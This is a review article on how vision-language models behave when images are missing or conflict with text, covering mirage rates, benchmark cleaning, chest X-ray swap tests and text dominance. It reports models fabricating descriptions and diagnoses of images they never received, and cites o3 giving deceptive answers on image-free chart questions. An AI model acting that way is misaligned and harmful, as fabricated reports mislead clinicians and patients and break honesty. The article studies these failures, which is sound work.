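Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made mirages more frequent, and most models then produced them 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Developers commonly use such instructions because they improve scores when the images are present. The models produced fewer mirages in the companies' chat interfaces than through their APIs, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included the words "Number of attachments: 1".

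The exact rates depend on a lenient definition. The judge, GPT-5, looked for an admission that the image was missing and did not check whether the response described anything visual. It also judged its own responses along with those of its competitors. But the behaviour also occurs outside these 200 questions. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found mirage rates of 57 to 75 per cent for 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields.

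To examine what a model invents, Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose a non-existent skin photograph, electrocardiogram, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together were considerably more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This bias toward disease is not very surprising, since the prompt asked for a "final diagnosis" and people seldom photograph healthy moles. A false normal result could do as much harm. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported clear lungs from a chest X-ray that did not exist, and a patient with pneumonia might have been sent home because of it.

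### The mirage score

The Stanford team then gave four models the questions from six standard tests, with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

A model that answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly without images and 80 per cent with them has a mirage score of 0.75. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without images. The figures for individual tests ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, and the medical tests were at the upper end.

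The mirage score gives credit for lucky guesses. If every question has four options, random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level from both accuracies, which in this example gives

(0.60 − 0.25) ÷ (0.80 − 0.25) ≈ 0.64.

The correction can matter much more than this. One small model had raw scores of 0.83 and 0.85 on two tests, but corrected scores of 0.27 and 0.66. Asadi and colleagues did not make this correction. One of their tests, VQA-RAD, has yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a model that guessed at random whenever the image was missing would have a mirage score of at least 0.5.

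The paper also reports that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the further gain from adding them. Every mirage score (accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them) would then be above 0.5, but some of the paper's own figures contradict this. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32 per cent) in MicroVQA, a microscopy test. With images it scored 68.8 per cent, so its mirage score was 0.47. On the expert medical questions of MedXpertQA-MM it was 0.49. The images helped this model a great deal, even though it could do better than chance without them.

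### Guessing, and a model that never had images

Telling a model that the image is missing can make it less accurate. Asadi and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-5.1's instructions saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. The model's accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in five.

They infer that the model exploits hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if an image were there, but not when it is asked to guess. That is possible, but the experiment covers only one model, and the added sentence also asked the model to write down its reasons, which might have affected its answers. Test designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need an image. Whatever the explanation, this method will miss some of them.

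To find out how far such patterns can go, the Stanford team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice dataset about chest X-rays. The model received no images. On questions it had not seen in training, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

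This result seriously undermines the test, because its answers must be highly predictable from the wording. It is weaker evidence about the radiologists and the leading multimodal models. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the experiment does not show that the multimodal models also got their answers from the wording.

### Cleaning a test

The Stanford team proposes B-Clean for tests that include questions models can answer without the images. Evaluators first give the questions, without the images, to every model they want to compare, and remove each question that at least one model answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. Applied to three tests with three models, B-Clean removed 74 to 77 per cent of the questions.

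| Accuracy before → after cleaning (%) | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed in first place on all three tests, while the other two models changed places on two of them.

The falls in the table do not measure the share of accuracy that had nothing to do with vision, because B-Clean also removes questions that models guess correctly. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49 per cent of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean will remove all of those, even if the image was needed to answer them. It also leaves only questions for which every model's answer without the image was wrong or missing. A model that often gives the same answer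 when it has the image can therefore do worse than chance. This may have happened to GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, where random guessing among five options would have given 20 per cent. Asadi and colleagues recommend cleaned tests only for ranking the models used in the cleaning.

### Chest radiographs from the wrong patient

The swap test gives more direct evidence about the models. In June 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues applied it to eight systems with openly available weights, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Five were VLMs, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a simple classifier that received only the image.

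The table shows how many originally correct answers each system kept after the radiograph was swapped for another. A perfect reader would keep all of them when the new radiograph had the same label and none when it had the opposite label.

| System | Input | Accuracy (%) | Kept, same label (%) | Kept, opposite label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image | 72.2 | 82.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8 | 77.7 | 46.4 |
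| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2 | 76.1 | 46.5 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6 | 86.4 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7 | 100 | 100 |

(The classifier answered only the 1,852 questions that ask whether a finding is present. The others ask whether a sentence from a report fits the radiograph.)

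LLaVA-Med-7B received every radiograph and answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the new radiograph had a different label, so it reacted to the images without following the label. The other three VLMs and the classifier followed the label, but when a new radiograph made their originally correct answers wrong, they still kept about half of those answers.

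Half of those answers can't be attributed to the language prior on this evidence, because the classifier, which never receives a question and has no language prior, still kept 40.5 per cent of its correct answers. Some of the kept answers must therefore have other causes, such as misreading the new radiograph. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the gap between the two "kept" columns equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement radiographs, which measures how well a system tells the two labels apart. The swap test clearly identifies a model that ignores images, but it can't separate poor image reading from a strong language prior in a model that uses them.

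MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the question, scored 55.3 per cent on the questions it answered, or 49.8 per cent if those it declined to answer count as errors. Always answering "no" would have scored 52.0 per cent. The model said "yes" to nearly every question about whether a finding was present, so its score depended almost entirely on how often "yes" was correct. It scored 91.8 per cent on a group of 452 questions for which "yes" was always correct, and 46.4 per cent on a group with roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

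The comparison with doctors depended just as much on the share of cases that contained the finding. On 200 cases, half of which contained it, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent and the eight systems scored 50 to 73 per cent. On another 80 cases, all of which contained the finding, LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" every time, so it scored 100 per cent and beat three radiologists.

In a further experiment, blacking out the area that a radiologist had marked as the evidence changed 18 to 34 per cent of the correct answers from the three VLMs that used the images. The models' confidence did not indicate which answers would stay the same. Gemma-4-26B was on average 97.9 per cent confident in the correct answers that changed and 99.7 per cent confident in those that did not. However, one of the two radiologists changed only 13 per cent of correct answers with the same areas blacked out (the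 other changed 38 per cent), so an unchanged answer can also mean that enough evidence remained visible elsewhere.

### Are the tests at fault, or the models?

*AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* argues that the Stanford results are evidence about the tests, not about the models' vision. A model does nothing wrong by using wording that gives the answer away, but its score then doesn't measure vision. The problem long predates today's models. In 2017, a model that ignored the images could answer 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in a popular visual test. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, takes the opposite view and calls the Stanford paper "damning".

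The objection is right about accuracy without images, because a model can interpret images well and still guess the answers to a badly written test without them. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, and Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA more than doubled when it had them.

Poor question design does not excuse the mirages. Phantom-0 has no correct answers to guess, and a model that reads out the number on a non-existent licence plate has failed whatever the quality of the question. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports removing the images from a set of chart questions and testing two models on them. The older model, o3, gave deceptive answers 87 per cent of the time, and gpt-5-thinking did so 9 per cent of the time. Both models received the same questions, so the difference must lie in the models. OpenAI had trained the newer one on tasks with missing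 content and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Asadi and colleagues still found frequent mirages in GPT-5 with other questions, settings and criteria, so a low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere.

Bad questions can also make models worse, because developers train models on questions much like those in the tests. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on geometry problems for 400 steps, this time with the real figures. In two runs, its accuracy on such problems rose from 17.5 per cent to 43.6 and 45.3 per cent, but its accuracy at finding a named point in a pair of drawings and reading the point's coordinate fell from 45.5 per cent to 40.7 and 41.3 per cent. The geometry score alone would not have revealed this decline. A larger model improved slightly at finding points after ordinary training, so the decline is not inevitable.

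### When an image fails to arrive

Outside a laboratory, images go missing for ordinary reasons, such as a failed upload, a program that drops an attachment when forwarding a request, or a camera that loses its connection. An error message from the model would cause a delay, but a mirage gives the next program, or the doctor, a report that looks normal.

Suppose a hospital's software sends a model 10,000 images a week, one in 1,000 fails to arrive, and the model produces a mirage in 60 per cent of those cases. Six patients a week would receive a report on an image the model never had. The true rate could be higher, because the software may add a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" before the upload fails, and that line made mirages more common in the Stanford experiments. In DriveBench, a test of driving models, the models also gave plausible answers without the camera images.

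A camera feed can also freeze, and the model then keeps receiving the last frame. A picture of an empty road from ten seconds ago is a genuine image of the right kind, and nothing in it shows that it is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues give two similar examples, a stale screenshot and a scan sent to the wrong place. They trained models to decline when an image was blank or did not match the question. After this training, mirages from blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were responses to a wrong image from the same field.

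Software can repeat the removal test while a system is running, by comparing the model's answer with the one it gives without the image. But ordinary code can detect many of these failures without a language model, by checking that a file has arrived, that the patient number on the scan matches the request, and that the latest camera frame is at most a fraction of a second old. If a check fails, the code can withhold the question from the model and report the problem itself.

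## Which input a model follows when text and image disagree

A modality conflict occurs when a camera image and a written description of the same scene imply different answers to a question. Unlike in a mirage, the model has the image and has to weigh it against the text.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, distinguish three types of conflict between text and image. In an object conflict, the text mentions something that is not in the image, as when a user asks what colour the ball is and the photograph shows a dog surfing with no ball. In an attribute conflict, the same object has different properties, such as a red apple in the text and a green one in the image. In a relationship conflict, the same objects are arranged differently, such as a cat that is on the table in the text and on the floor in the image.

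Their formal condition for an object conflict is that the objects in the text are not a subset of those in the image, Obj(T) ⊈ Obj(V). This condition doesn't cover omissions, which matter a great deal with sensor data. If an object list leaves out a visible pedestrian but everything on it is in the image, the condition is not met. Excluding omissions makes sense for ordinary captions, which leave out most of what a picture contains without conflicting with it. But readers expect an object list to be complete. Whether an omission counts as a conflict therefore depends on what the text is supposed to cover.

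### "Blind faith in text"

Text dominance is the general name for a model's tendency to follow the text in such conflicts. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) called it "blind faith in text" in *Words or Vision*. They tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions about everyday photographs, documents, mathematical figures and the brands of websites. They paired each question separately with three texts, which made 16,500 test items. The matching text supported the correct answer, the corrupted text supported a wrong one, and the irrelevant text was a passage from Wikipedia. In the brand task, the corrupted text was web page code containing another company's name, a trick that phishing sites use. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might be wrong.

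The researchers also asked each question with only the image and with only the text, and kept the cases where the two answers differed. The text preference ratio is the number of these cases in which the model gave its text-only answer when given both inputs, divided by the number in which it gave either its text-only or its image-only answer.

| Text preference ratio with corrupted text (%) | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Brands |
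|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |

"Blind" fairly describes some of these models, all now superseded. Claude Haiku's ratio on photographs was 87 per cent when the text was right and 83 per cent when it was wrong. The description doesn't fit Claude Sonnet, whose accuracy on photographs was slightly higher with corrupted text (68.2 per cent) than with none (66.9). The ratio can also understate the harm from corrupted text, because it ignores answers that match neither input. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio on photographs was a modest 29 per cent, but corrupted text reduced its accuracy on them from 85.5 to 50.8 per cent.

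Larger models followed corrupted text somewhat less often. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the ratio on photographs fell from 86 per cent with 7 billion parameters to 74 per cent with 13 billion and 68 per cent with 34 billion. The smallest model followed correct and corrupted text equally often. The 13-billion model followed corrupted text about 12 points less often than correct text, and the gap was no wider for the largest model. Instructions had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio from 16.8 to 14.2 per cent.

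Deng and colleagues found that which input a model followed depended on how certain it was about each one. They measured certainty as the probability the model assigned to its own answer when given only the text or only the image. Models tended to give the text answer when they were certain about the text and uncertain about the image, and the image answer in the opposite case. When they were uncertain about both, they often gave an answer that matched neither. These results are hard to explain if models simply follow the text regardless of the image.

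The researchers suggest that this happens because VLMs learn from far more plain text than text paired with images. Under some assumptions, they prove an upper limit on a model's expected error for each kind of data, and the limit is higher for paired data when plain text dominates the training set. But a higher limit does not mean that the actual error is higher, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

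### The order of the inputs

Deng and colleagues also reported that one model, Phi-3.5, followed the text more when the text came before the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, found a flaw in this comparison. Deng and colleagues had swapped the image with a block containing the description, the task instructions and the warning, so the instructions moved along with the evidence.

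A replication with a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reproduced the finding. Moving the image to the end reduced the model's accuracy from 42.6 to 28.9 per cent. A further test compared two layouts on 807 questions that the model could answer from either the text or the image alone. With the original layout, moving the image to the end reduced the share of image answers by 28.6 percentage points. When the instructions and warning stayed at the beginning, the same move increased that share by 9.5 points, reversing the reported effect of order.

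The main experiments tested three vision models on two sets of photographs and three speech models on two sets of recordings. Each prompt was an everyday request that told the model to answer from the attached photograph or recording, then gave the attachment and a conflicting description in either order, and ended with the question. In all twelve combinations of model and set, the models gave the answer supported by the attachment more often when the attachment came after the description, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. Pixtral-12B answered 91.5 per cent of one set correctly from the photograph alone. With a false description added, it scored 23.5 per cent when the photograph came first and 35.6 per cent when it came second. Most of the order effect remained when the prompt explicitly told the model to give the image priority in a conflict.

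The vision models had only 3 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to input order. Still, an engineer who puts the camera frame before the object list may unintentionally give the list extra weight.

### Models and tasks that favour the image

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, replied directly to Deng and colleagues. They paired images with false captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to report either the image or the caption. The question specifies which input to report, so following the other one is clearly an error. Nearly all the models became less accurate when the inputs conflicted. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption than the image, so they favoured the image.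 Qwen2.5-VL favoured the caption on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and was fairly balanced on the others.

Preferences also vary with the task. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) altered the text accompanying graphs, functions, polynomials, science questions and photographs. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly when text and image agreed. Their bias score is the percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text. It ranged from −74.4 to +56.8, depending on the model and task.

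In one task, the models had to find the roots of a polynomial, the points where its curve crosses zero. The text gave an equation, and the image showed a curve with one different root. For a straight line, the models relied heavily on the equation, which takes one step to solve. For polynomials of degree 2 and higher, they increasingly used the curve, where the roots are visible. In another task, they had to decide whether two points in a network were connected. *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, Megagon Labs' summary of the research, reports that the models relied on the text for networks with fewer than 10 links and almost entirely on the image for those with 32 or more.

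Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that models tend to follow whichever input seems easier to use. When asked which input would be easier, the stronger models usually named the one they had followed. The pattern was less clear for weaker models, and on hard science questions many answers were wrong.

More recent models also vary in which source they follow. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash on 229 charts, each paired with a written report that gave a different figure. The prompt described the two as conflicting sources of equal standing. When the chart was slightly blurred, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5 per cent of the answers that matched either source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash in 14.4 per cent. Both followed the report much more often when the blur was moderate or heavy, which is sensible when a chart is hard to read.

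In a second test, however, GPT-5.6-Luna favoured text over images. It received a picture of one written arithmetic problem and the plain text of another. When both were perfectly legible, it solved the plain-text problem in 60 per cent of the attributable answers in one run and 66 per cent in another. Ghosh and colleagues could not identify why the results of the two tests differed, because the tests differ in several ways. The charts' graphics probably do not explain it, since six smaller models behaved similarly when a picture of a table replaced the chart.

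Misleading text can also be part of the image. For *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the signs in 5,111 photographs and asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where each photograph was taken. The median error was 282 km with the original signs and 1,347 km with signs that pointed to a conflicting place. When the false place could be found on a map, 6.5 to 20.1 per cent of guesses were within 50 km of it, depending on the model. Unrelated text also made the guesses worse, so not all of the added error came from following the sign.

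More capable models were not always better at resisting misleading signs. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL outscored the 30-billion version with the original signs (42.8 against 38.9 out of 100) but scored lower with the misleading ones (25.5 against 29.0).

### Telling the model to put the image first

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (September 2026), Lai and Huang reported that a simple remedy, telling the model to believe the image, is unreliable. They call the failure contextual sycophancy, although the pressure comes from a supplied sentence, not from a user who insists on an answer.

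The 998 cases include 499 images that contradict common sense. For each of these images, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and a false sentence supporting what people normally expect. The ordinary prompt already told the model to give the image priority, and a second prompt used stronger wording. In a two-stage method, the model first described the image without seeing the sentence. In a second call, it received the question, the sentence and its own description, with instructions to prefer the description if it was confident.

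| Accuracy on unusual images (%) | No text | False text, ordinary image-first prompt | False text, stronger prompt | False text, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 50.5 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3 | 66.7 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 62.3 | 80.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 68.3 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 68.0 |

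With the ordinary image-first prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false claim in 92 per cent of cases. The stronger wording helped a lot, but the model was still wrong about half the time. Withholding the sentence from the first stage worked much better. Part of that gain came from having two stages, since GPT-5.1 scored 63.7 per cent when both stages included the sentence.

The other five models were more accurate with the false sentence than with no text. Lai and Huang suggest that a false sentence can still direct a model to the relevant subject. Without any text, the models may have given the common-sense answer.

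The results also depended on the source of the false text. When GPT-4o wrote new sentences for 100 of the unusual images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0 per cent with the ordinary prompt. The stronger prompt raised this to 84.0 per cent but lowered the scores of the three other models tested by 5 to 9 points. The 7.9 per cent figure is therefore evidence of a serious weakness under particular conditions, not an estimate of how often GPT-5.1 makes this mistake in normal use. There is also some doubt about the test material, because sentences meant to be true reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3 to 17.8 per cent, and nobody had separately checked that they were true.

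### Combining two sources that disagree

These tests count an answer as text-following or image-following, but sometimes neither answer is justified. For example, a driving model might receive an object list with no pedestrian and an image with what looks like a leg beside a parked van. On such streets, 5 per cent of frames contain a pedestrian. The detector that produced the list misses 10 per cent of pedestrians and correctly reports no pedestrian in 98 per cent of scenes without one.

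Of 1,000 frames, 50 contain a pedestrian, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 5 of them. It correctly reports no pedestrian in 931 of the other 950. When the detector reports no pedestrian, the probability that one is present is therefore 5 ÷ 936, or about 0.5 per cent.

If a shape like the one in the camera image is 20 times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is present as when the scene is empty, the odds of a pedestrian rise from 5 : 931 to 100 : 931, a probability of 100 ÷ 1,031, or about 10 per cent. This assumes that the camera and the detector make independent errors, so that once it is known whether a pedestrian is there, the lack of a detection gives no further information about the shape.

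A 10 per cent chance of a person in the road is a reason to slow down, but it does not justify stating either "there is a pedestrian", which would be wrong nine times in ten, or "the road is clear", which would be wrong one time in ten.

The same calculation becomes a sum if each piece of evidence is expressed as a logarithm. The prior contributes ln(5/95) = −2.94, the silence ln(0.10/0.98) = −2.28 and the camera ln(20) = +3.00. The total, −2.23, corresponds to a probability of 9.7 per cent.

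Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found that small VLMs combine text and images approximately as a biased Bayesian observer would. They borrowed the idea from research on human perception. Experiments in that field showed that people rely less on sight when their view is blurred, whereas psychologists had previously thought that one sense dominated another.

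Barua and colleagues used 2,765 questions with conflicting text and images. They blurred the images and replaced words in the texts to varying degrees. For each question, they measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other with no evidence, with the text alone and with the image alone. From these they predicted its preference with both:

preference = prior + β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence.

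All the terms are logarithms of odds, as in the pedestrian example, and the two β values are weights fitted to the model. Both would be 1 for an unbiased observer. The researchers fitted the weights using cases where at most one input was degraded, then predicted cases where both were. The formula explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variation for three models and 69 per cent for the fourth. A rule that followed only the more decisive input did much worse, so the models were blending their inputs.

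This analysis separates two reasons a model may follow the text, which are that the text evidence is stronger or that the model gives text more weight. With clean inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, largely because the text stated an answer while the image needed interpretation. The models often gave more weight to the image. Qwen3.5-4B gave text evidence about two-thirds of the weight of image evidence on both documents and street scenes. It leaned towards the image on documents, where the text was 1.4 times as strong, and towards the text on street scenes, where it was 2.9 times as strong. Much of the apparent preference for text may therefore be a response to clear wording.

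Unequal weights can still do harm. If a model gives full weight to the absence of a detection but a weight of only 0.7 to the camera cue, it puts the probability of a pedestrian at about 4 per cent instead of 10. That ratio is close to the most text-favouring one that Barua and colleagues measured.

### Is following the text an error?

A model should give more weight to the source that is right more often, which may well be the text. For example, the text might report a distance that radar measured in fog, when a camera shows only grey. Suppose the text is right 95 per cent of the time and a model reads images correctly 85 per cent of the time, roughly what Qwen2-VL-7B scored on photographs without text. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the two will disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases, and the text will be right in 77 per cent of those, so a model that can choose only one should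 follow the text.

Tests with corrupted text cannot show the benefit of using text, because the text in them is always wrong. When Deng and colleagues supplied matching text, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on photographs rose from 85.5 to 92.8 per cent. Removing the real signs in *SIGNPOST-Bench* made all 20 models worse at locating photographs. Lai and Huang themselves warn against always putting the image first, since an image can be ambiguous, of poor quality or deceptive.

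This is a good argument for weighting sources by their reliability, but it does not show that the models do so. A rational observer would reach the same conclusion whichever source came first, but the models in the order experiments did not. Barua and colleagues do not claim that models are rational either. Their "text evidence" measures how far a text moves the model, and a clearly worded false report can move it as far as a true one. The prompts in these tests gave no error rates for either source, so the models had little basis for weighting them.

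The weight given to a reading has to depend on the conditions in which it was made, because a detector with a good average record can still be unreliable in some of them. The detector in the example misses 10 per cent of pedestrians overall, but suppose it misses 60 per cent of them in the dark. If everything else stays the same, the probability of a pedestrian at night is about 39 per cent instead of 10. Anyone who relied on the overall figure would trust the detector too much in the dark.

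Pezeshkpour and colleagues hold that a model should ideally report a conflict instead of choosing either answer. This is clearly right for a radiologist with time to look again. A driving system cannot wait for someone to resolve the conflict, but it can report that the detector found nothing, that the camera shows a possible person, and that the chance of a person being there is about 10 per cent. The planner can then slow the vehicle without anyone deciding which source was correct.

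Models notice conflicts inconsistently. According to Megagon Labs, GPT-4o detected 87.3 per cent of the mismatches between functions and their curves when asked directly. In a smaller experiment with the edited signs, Gemini-2.5-Flash identified 14.2 per cent of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini identified 32.8 per cent. Warning the models about conflicts in the prompt raised Gemini's figure to 49.0 per cent but lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 19.3 per cent.

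Most of the tests also discouraged models from reporting a conflict. Ghosh and colleagues required a single answer, the standard prompt in *SIGNPOST-Bench* forbade models to refuse, and Lai and Huang gave an uncertain answer half marks. None of these three tests would have given full credit to the answer "probably no pedestrian, but slow down".

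## Misleading clinical text in chest X-ray reading

Radiologists usually have some text to read alongside a chest X-ray. The referring doctor's request gives the reason for the examination, known as the indication, and the hospital's records may include reports on earlier X-rays. This text is legitimate evidence. A white patch at the base of a lung could be pneumonia, fluid or collapsed tissue, and a week of fever makes pneumonia more likely. A small nodule is less worrying if a report from five years ago describes the same one.

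*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that clinical information makes radiologists more accurate and more confident. The gain on ordinary X-rays can be small. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment in which five radiologists' mean accuracy rose from 77 to 80 per cent when they had relevant information. One study in the review, with 247 chest X-rays, found no significant difference.

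### How the text goes wrong

Clinical text was unreliable long before language models. According to *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology*, the request form is often the radiologist's only source of the patient's history, and clinicians usually do not update that history in time after an operation. In one case, the form did not indicate a possible complication after surgery for cancer of the gullet. The radiologists described the expected changes but did not mention an abnormal opening between the gullet and the windpipe. In a study of 315 CT and MRI examinations, cited in a review by Castillo and colleagues, incomplete or inaccurate requests could have affected the interpretation of 43 per cent.

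Software now attaches clinical text to chest X-rays automatically, by retrieving old reports or generating a draft. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) warn in *MC-CXR* that this text may be out of date, belong to another patient, summarise the record inaccurately or be only a preliminary draft.

Suppose a patient had fluid around the left lung in March, but it was gone by the time of a new X-ray in November. The software retrieves the most recent chest report, from March, and shortens it to "left pleural effusion", the medical term for such fluid. The finding was correct in March, but without the date a model cannot distinguish it from a description of the November X-ray. Draft reports can also mislead. If one model drafts a report from an X-ray and a second model receives both the draft and the X-ray, their agreement may not be independent confirmation, because the second model may have relied on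 the draft.

### Text and image from different patients

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (May 2026), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues deliberately mismatched text and image in 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest radiographs and their reports. Half of the radiographs were normal, and each of the others had exactly one of five abnormalities, such as an enlarged heart or a pleural effusion. Eight models had to classify each case as normal or abnormal.

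In one condition, the researchers kept the radiograph and replaced its text with text from a patient with the opposite label. In another, they kept the text and replaced the radiograph. They also tested each input alone.

| Accuracy | Matching pair | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
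| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Both swaps gave the models a text and an image with opposite labels, and they differed only in scoring. The correct answer was the image's label after the text swap and the text's label after the image swap. After the text swap, GPT-5 matched the image's label in 18 per cent of cases, and so matched the text's label in the other 82 per cent. After the image swap, it also matched the text's label in 82 per cent. The scores of 0.18 and 0.82 therefore reflect the same result. GPT-5 matched the text's label 83 per cent of the time when it had no image at all, so a contradictory radiograph made almost no difference to its answers.

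The fall from 0.83 to 0.18 also overstates the harm done by the false text. GPT-5 scored only 0.67 from the radiographs alone, so it would have scored about 0.67 after the text swap if it had ignored the text. The drop from 0.67 to 0.18 is a fairer measure, and it is still very large. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA were at chance with the image alone, so they had no useful reading of the image for the text to override. Prompting the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

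The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after one input changes. Restrepo and colleagues report a flip rate of 0.619 for GPT-5 after the text swap, but their accuracies imply a higher one. GPT-5 was right in about 830 cases before the swap and 180 after it. Even if all 180 were among the original 830, the other 650 answers became wrong, which gives a flip rate of about 0.78.

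Old reports had much less effect on the strongest models. In a second experiment, the models received a radiograph and matching text, along with up to five reports dated 3 to 12 months earlier. GPT-5 wrote these reports, which covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. The reports were all normal if the current radiograph was abnormal, and vice versa. With all five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

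The researchers call this history irrelevant, which is fair for the knee but not for the earlier chest X-ray, whose report contradicted the current findings. Encouragingly, the two leading models handled that report as well. But the prompt still contained the correct current text, so they could have succeeded without using the image by relying on the more recent text, which the dates would have helped them identify.

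### Whether the text gave the answer away

The labels in MIMIC-CXR themselves come from text. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes how software extracted them from each report's impression, which is the radiologist's summary, or from the findings section if there was no impression. A model that receives those sections has the source of the label in its prompt. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026) argues that these sections must be kept separate from the indication, which exists before anyone has read the radiograph.

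Restrepo and colleagues describe their text both as a report of the radiological findings and as the indication or history. In an earlier paper, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues used the same swaps and put the radiology reports themselves into the prompt. We can't tell from the text-only accuracy of 0.83 which kind of text the later experiment used. It seems high for a referral note and low for a strong model with a complete report, but the labels are noisy enough that even a perfect reader of the reports would lose points. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that one expert disagreed with the label in 58 of 120 sampled MIMIC-CXR cases and another in 49, in part because the extraction software had misread context and negations.

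If the prompts contained complete reports, the original score of 0.83 mainly measures reading comprehension. It is also reasonable for a model that judges radiographs correctly two times in three to rely on a radiologist's finished report over its own reading. The experiment would still show that models fail to detect a report filed under the wrong patient, which is a real danger, but not that a mistaken referral note would mislead them as much.

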